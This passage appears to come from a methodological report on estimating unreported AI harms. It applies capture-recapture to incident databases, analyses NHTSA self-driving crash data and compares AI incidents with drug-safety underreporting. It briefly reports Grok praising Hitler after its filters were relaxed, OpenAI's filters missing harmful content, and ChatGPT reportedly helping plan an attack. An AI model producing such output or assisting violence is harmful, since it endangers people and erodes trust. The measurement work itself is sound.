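Applying capture-recapture to the AIID and the OECD monitor would give an estimate of AI harms that is far too low. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harms in a year and newspapers report 500 of them. If one database includes 200 of the 500 and the other independently includes 250, about 100 cases will be in both. The formula then gives 200 × 250 / 100, or 500, which is the number of harms in the news and leaves out the other 9,500.

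Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably draw on many of the same sources. Feldman and colleagues note that different news-based collections of police killings contain almost the same cases, which is presumably why they compared one with death certificates. Even those two lists were not fully independent, because journalists and coroners both rely on information from the police.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the lists are linked. The number of cases on neither list is:

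missing = θ × (cases only on the first × cases only on the second) / cases on both

Here θ is the odds that a case on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that a case missing from the first list is on the second. If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the result is the same as with the simple formula, which gives 44 missing deaths for the police killings. If θ were 3, 133 deaths would be missing, but the total would rise by less than 8% because the newspaper's list was nearly complete. In the invented example of the two AI databases, θ is about 64.

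Two lists drawn from sources other than the news would still produce too low an estimate if both were better at finding the same kind of harm. For example, if there were 1,000 vivid harms, of which each list independently caught 40%, and 9,000 quiet ones, of which each caught 1%, each list would contain 490 cases. They would share about 161, so the estimated total would be roughly 1,500 instead of 10,000. Analysing the two kinds of harm separately would solve this in theory, but the lists would share only about one quiet case, which is too few for a useful estimate.

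Researchers cannot detect such links with only two lists, so the review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. Only one of the studies it covers did so. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) shows how a model that combines several reporting systems could handle incidents of very different sizes. It estimates both how many incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. Estimates for AI incidents would likewise need to cover both incidents and people affected, since one entry may concern a single user and another an entire country's benefit claimants.

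Matching would also be harder for AI. Feldman and colleagues matched most of the deaths using names, ages and dates, but many AI incidents have no named victim and no clear date. If analysts failed to recognise half of the shared cases, the estimated total would double. Overlap between the sources could therefore make an estimate for AI too low while poor matching made it too high, and analysts would have no way to tell which error was larger.

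Adding more lists will not reveal people who have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as users who are grateful for a chatbot's bad advice.

### Crashes of self-driving cars

Road safety is one of the few areas where analysts can estimate a rate of harm from AI with reasonable confidence. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash and the crash caused an injury or certain kinds of property damage. This requirement applies whether or not the software was at fault, so a company cannot leave out a crash because it blames another driver.

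| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Crashes nearly doubled, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so the crash rate fell by about 40%. Most of the crashes damaged property but injured no one.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive, so the mileage is an estimate. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the published mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, assuming that it drove either 49% of the industry's miles, its share by one measure, or 68%, its share of crash reports. The estimated rate is about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the 49% share and about 7.5 with the 68% share. Both are lower than the 2024 rate.

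A bigger problem is that NHTSA changed its reporting rules on 16 June 2025, raising the threshold for minor crashes and no longer requiring several companies to report the same crash. According to the Automotive Service Association, a trade body, crashes with damage under $1,000 no longer have to be reported. Part of the fall may therefore come from the new rules, and the calculation does not adjust for them. For the rate to have stayed at 9.4, the new rules would have to have excluded about 740 crashes in 2025, although they applied for only half the year. That would be a very large effect, but minor damage is common enough in these data that it cannot be ruled out. Analysts could settle the question by comparing only crashes serious enough to be reportable under both sets of rules.

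Mandatory reporting works less well for ordinary cars with driver assistance, in which a person must still watch the road. These cars usually belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA warns that a company may never hear about a crash unless the owner contacts it, and that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new rules did little about underreporting by companies.

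### How far the drug comparison holds

Trained staff in the Swiss hospitals reported only a few percent of serious drug reactions, even though the law required them to report. Untrained people with no such duty probably report no larger a share of comparable harms from AI.

Drug safety also has a fairly settled definition of a case, whereas the count of AI incidents depends partly on who is counting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that in May 2024 the AIID held 657 incidents and AIAAIC, which also accepts "controversies", held 905. Multiplying both counts by 16.7 widens the gap from 248 entries to more than 4,000 estimated incidents. Some of the gap may reflect how hard each collection's contributors searched, but without an agreed definition nobody can say how much.

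The hospital studies worked because each patient had a chart that reviewers could search. No comparable record exists for a person whose opinions shift while using a writing assistant, or for a neighbourhood whose residents pay more for credit. An underreporting rate measured only on harms that leave good records would omit these harms, however carefully researchers worked.

Exposure is also often unknown. Regulators can usually find out how many packets of a medicine were sold by pharmacies, but no one keeps a national count of facial recognition searches by American state and local police. Mengesha and colleagues found about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years, and two documented wrongful arrests each year from 2022 to 2024. They could not tell whether the risk to someone arrested after such a search was rising or falling.

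These differences suggest that the gap is larger for AI than for drugs, but there are also reasons to expect a smaller gap, at least for some harms.

A drug company cannot watch what happens each time someone takes a tablet, but a chatbot company can search its logs of every conversation, as OpenAI did to produce its 0.15% estimate. The software that searches the logs makes mistakes, however. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. Findings from logs also reach public databases only if the company publishes them.

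Some AI failures become public almost immediately. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, praised Hitler after an update relaxed its safety filters. Stanford HAI notes that screenshots spread across the platform within hours and that the developer suspended the chatbot's text replies. Applying a multiplier of 16.7 to failures like this would mean that, for each one, about 16 similar and equally visible failures went unnoticed, which is very unlikely.

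Deaths and serious injuries attract lawsuits, which give journalists documents to report on. Excluding general articles, most of the OECD monitor's entries on chatbots and self-harm concern physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed. *The Guardian* found 93% of police killings, which shows how complete a news-based collection can be when the event is dramatic and somebody looks for it systematically. But a family can sue a chatbot company only if they find the conversations, and if nobody checked the phone, the death would look like any other suicide.

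Since the arguments support a higher multiplier for some harms and a lower one for others, a single multiplier for the whole AIID has little meaning. Suppose half of its 362 incidents for 2025 are conspicuous harms, of which the database records one in two, and the other half are quiet harms, of which it records one in 1,000. The first group would represent 362 harms and the second 181,000. Almost the entire estimate would come from the harms whose capture rate is hardest to measure. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

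### Why trends can survive missing reports

If a database records the same share of incidents each year, its count grows at the same rate as the true total, however small that share is. Stanford HAI reports 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The table shows what this increase would mean under different assumptions about the share recorded.

| Share recorded, 2024 | Share recorded, 2025 | Estimated incidents, 2024 | Estimated incidents, 2025 | Change |
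|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 3,900 | 6,000 | +55% |
| 2% | 2% | 11,700 | 18,100 | +55% |
| 4% | 6% | 5,800 | 6,000 | +4% |
| 4% | 8% | 5,800 | 4,500 | −22% |

In the third row, the underreporting rate falls only from 96% to 94%, yet nearly all of the growth disappears. No existing study of AI incidents could detect a change that small. When a database records such a small share of incidents, a few more contributors or a burst of press interest can produce a trend even if the number of incidents hasn't changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AIID's entries, therefore treats trends in the data as indicative only.

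Delays also distort the comparison between years. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that some incidents newly added to the AI Incident Database (AIID) had come to light late or waited some time for processing. In September 2026, the latest reports on the AIID's front page included the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for tracking his wife with a licence-plate reader, and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. The attack was recognised as an AI incident only when the indictment revealed how he had prepared. The database has had longer to collect such cases from earlier years, so a fair comparison would use counts taken the same length of time after each year ended.

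The trend in the exposure estimate for self-harm likewise holds however much OpenAI's difficult tests exaggerate failure rates, provided they exaggerate every model's rate by the same factor. Even if that factor is ten, the number of undesired responses still grew by a factor of 1.7 from 2024 to 2025. Some evidence suggests that the exaggeration was stable between the two versions of GPT-5, since failures fell by 61% in the tests and by an estimated 65% in real traffic. OpenAI has published no such comparison for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which accounts for most of the estimated improvement.

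Sometimes the group that supplies the reports changes. Mengesha and colleagues studied data breaches in finance using annual reports that the telecoms company Verizon compiles from police, insurers and security firms. Recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Because different organisations contribute data each year and the size of most victims was unknown, Mengesha and colleagues attributed the apparent fall to noise and declined to say which way the trend was going.
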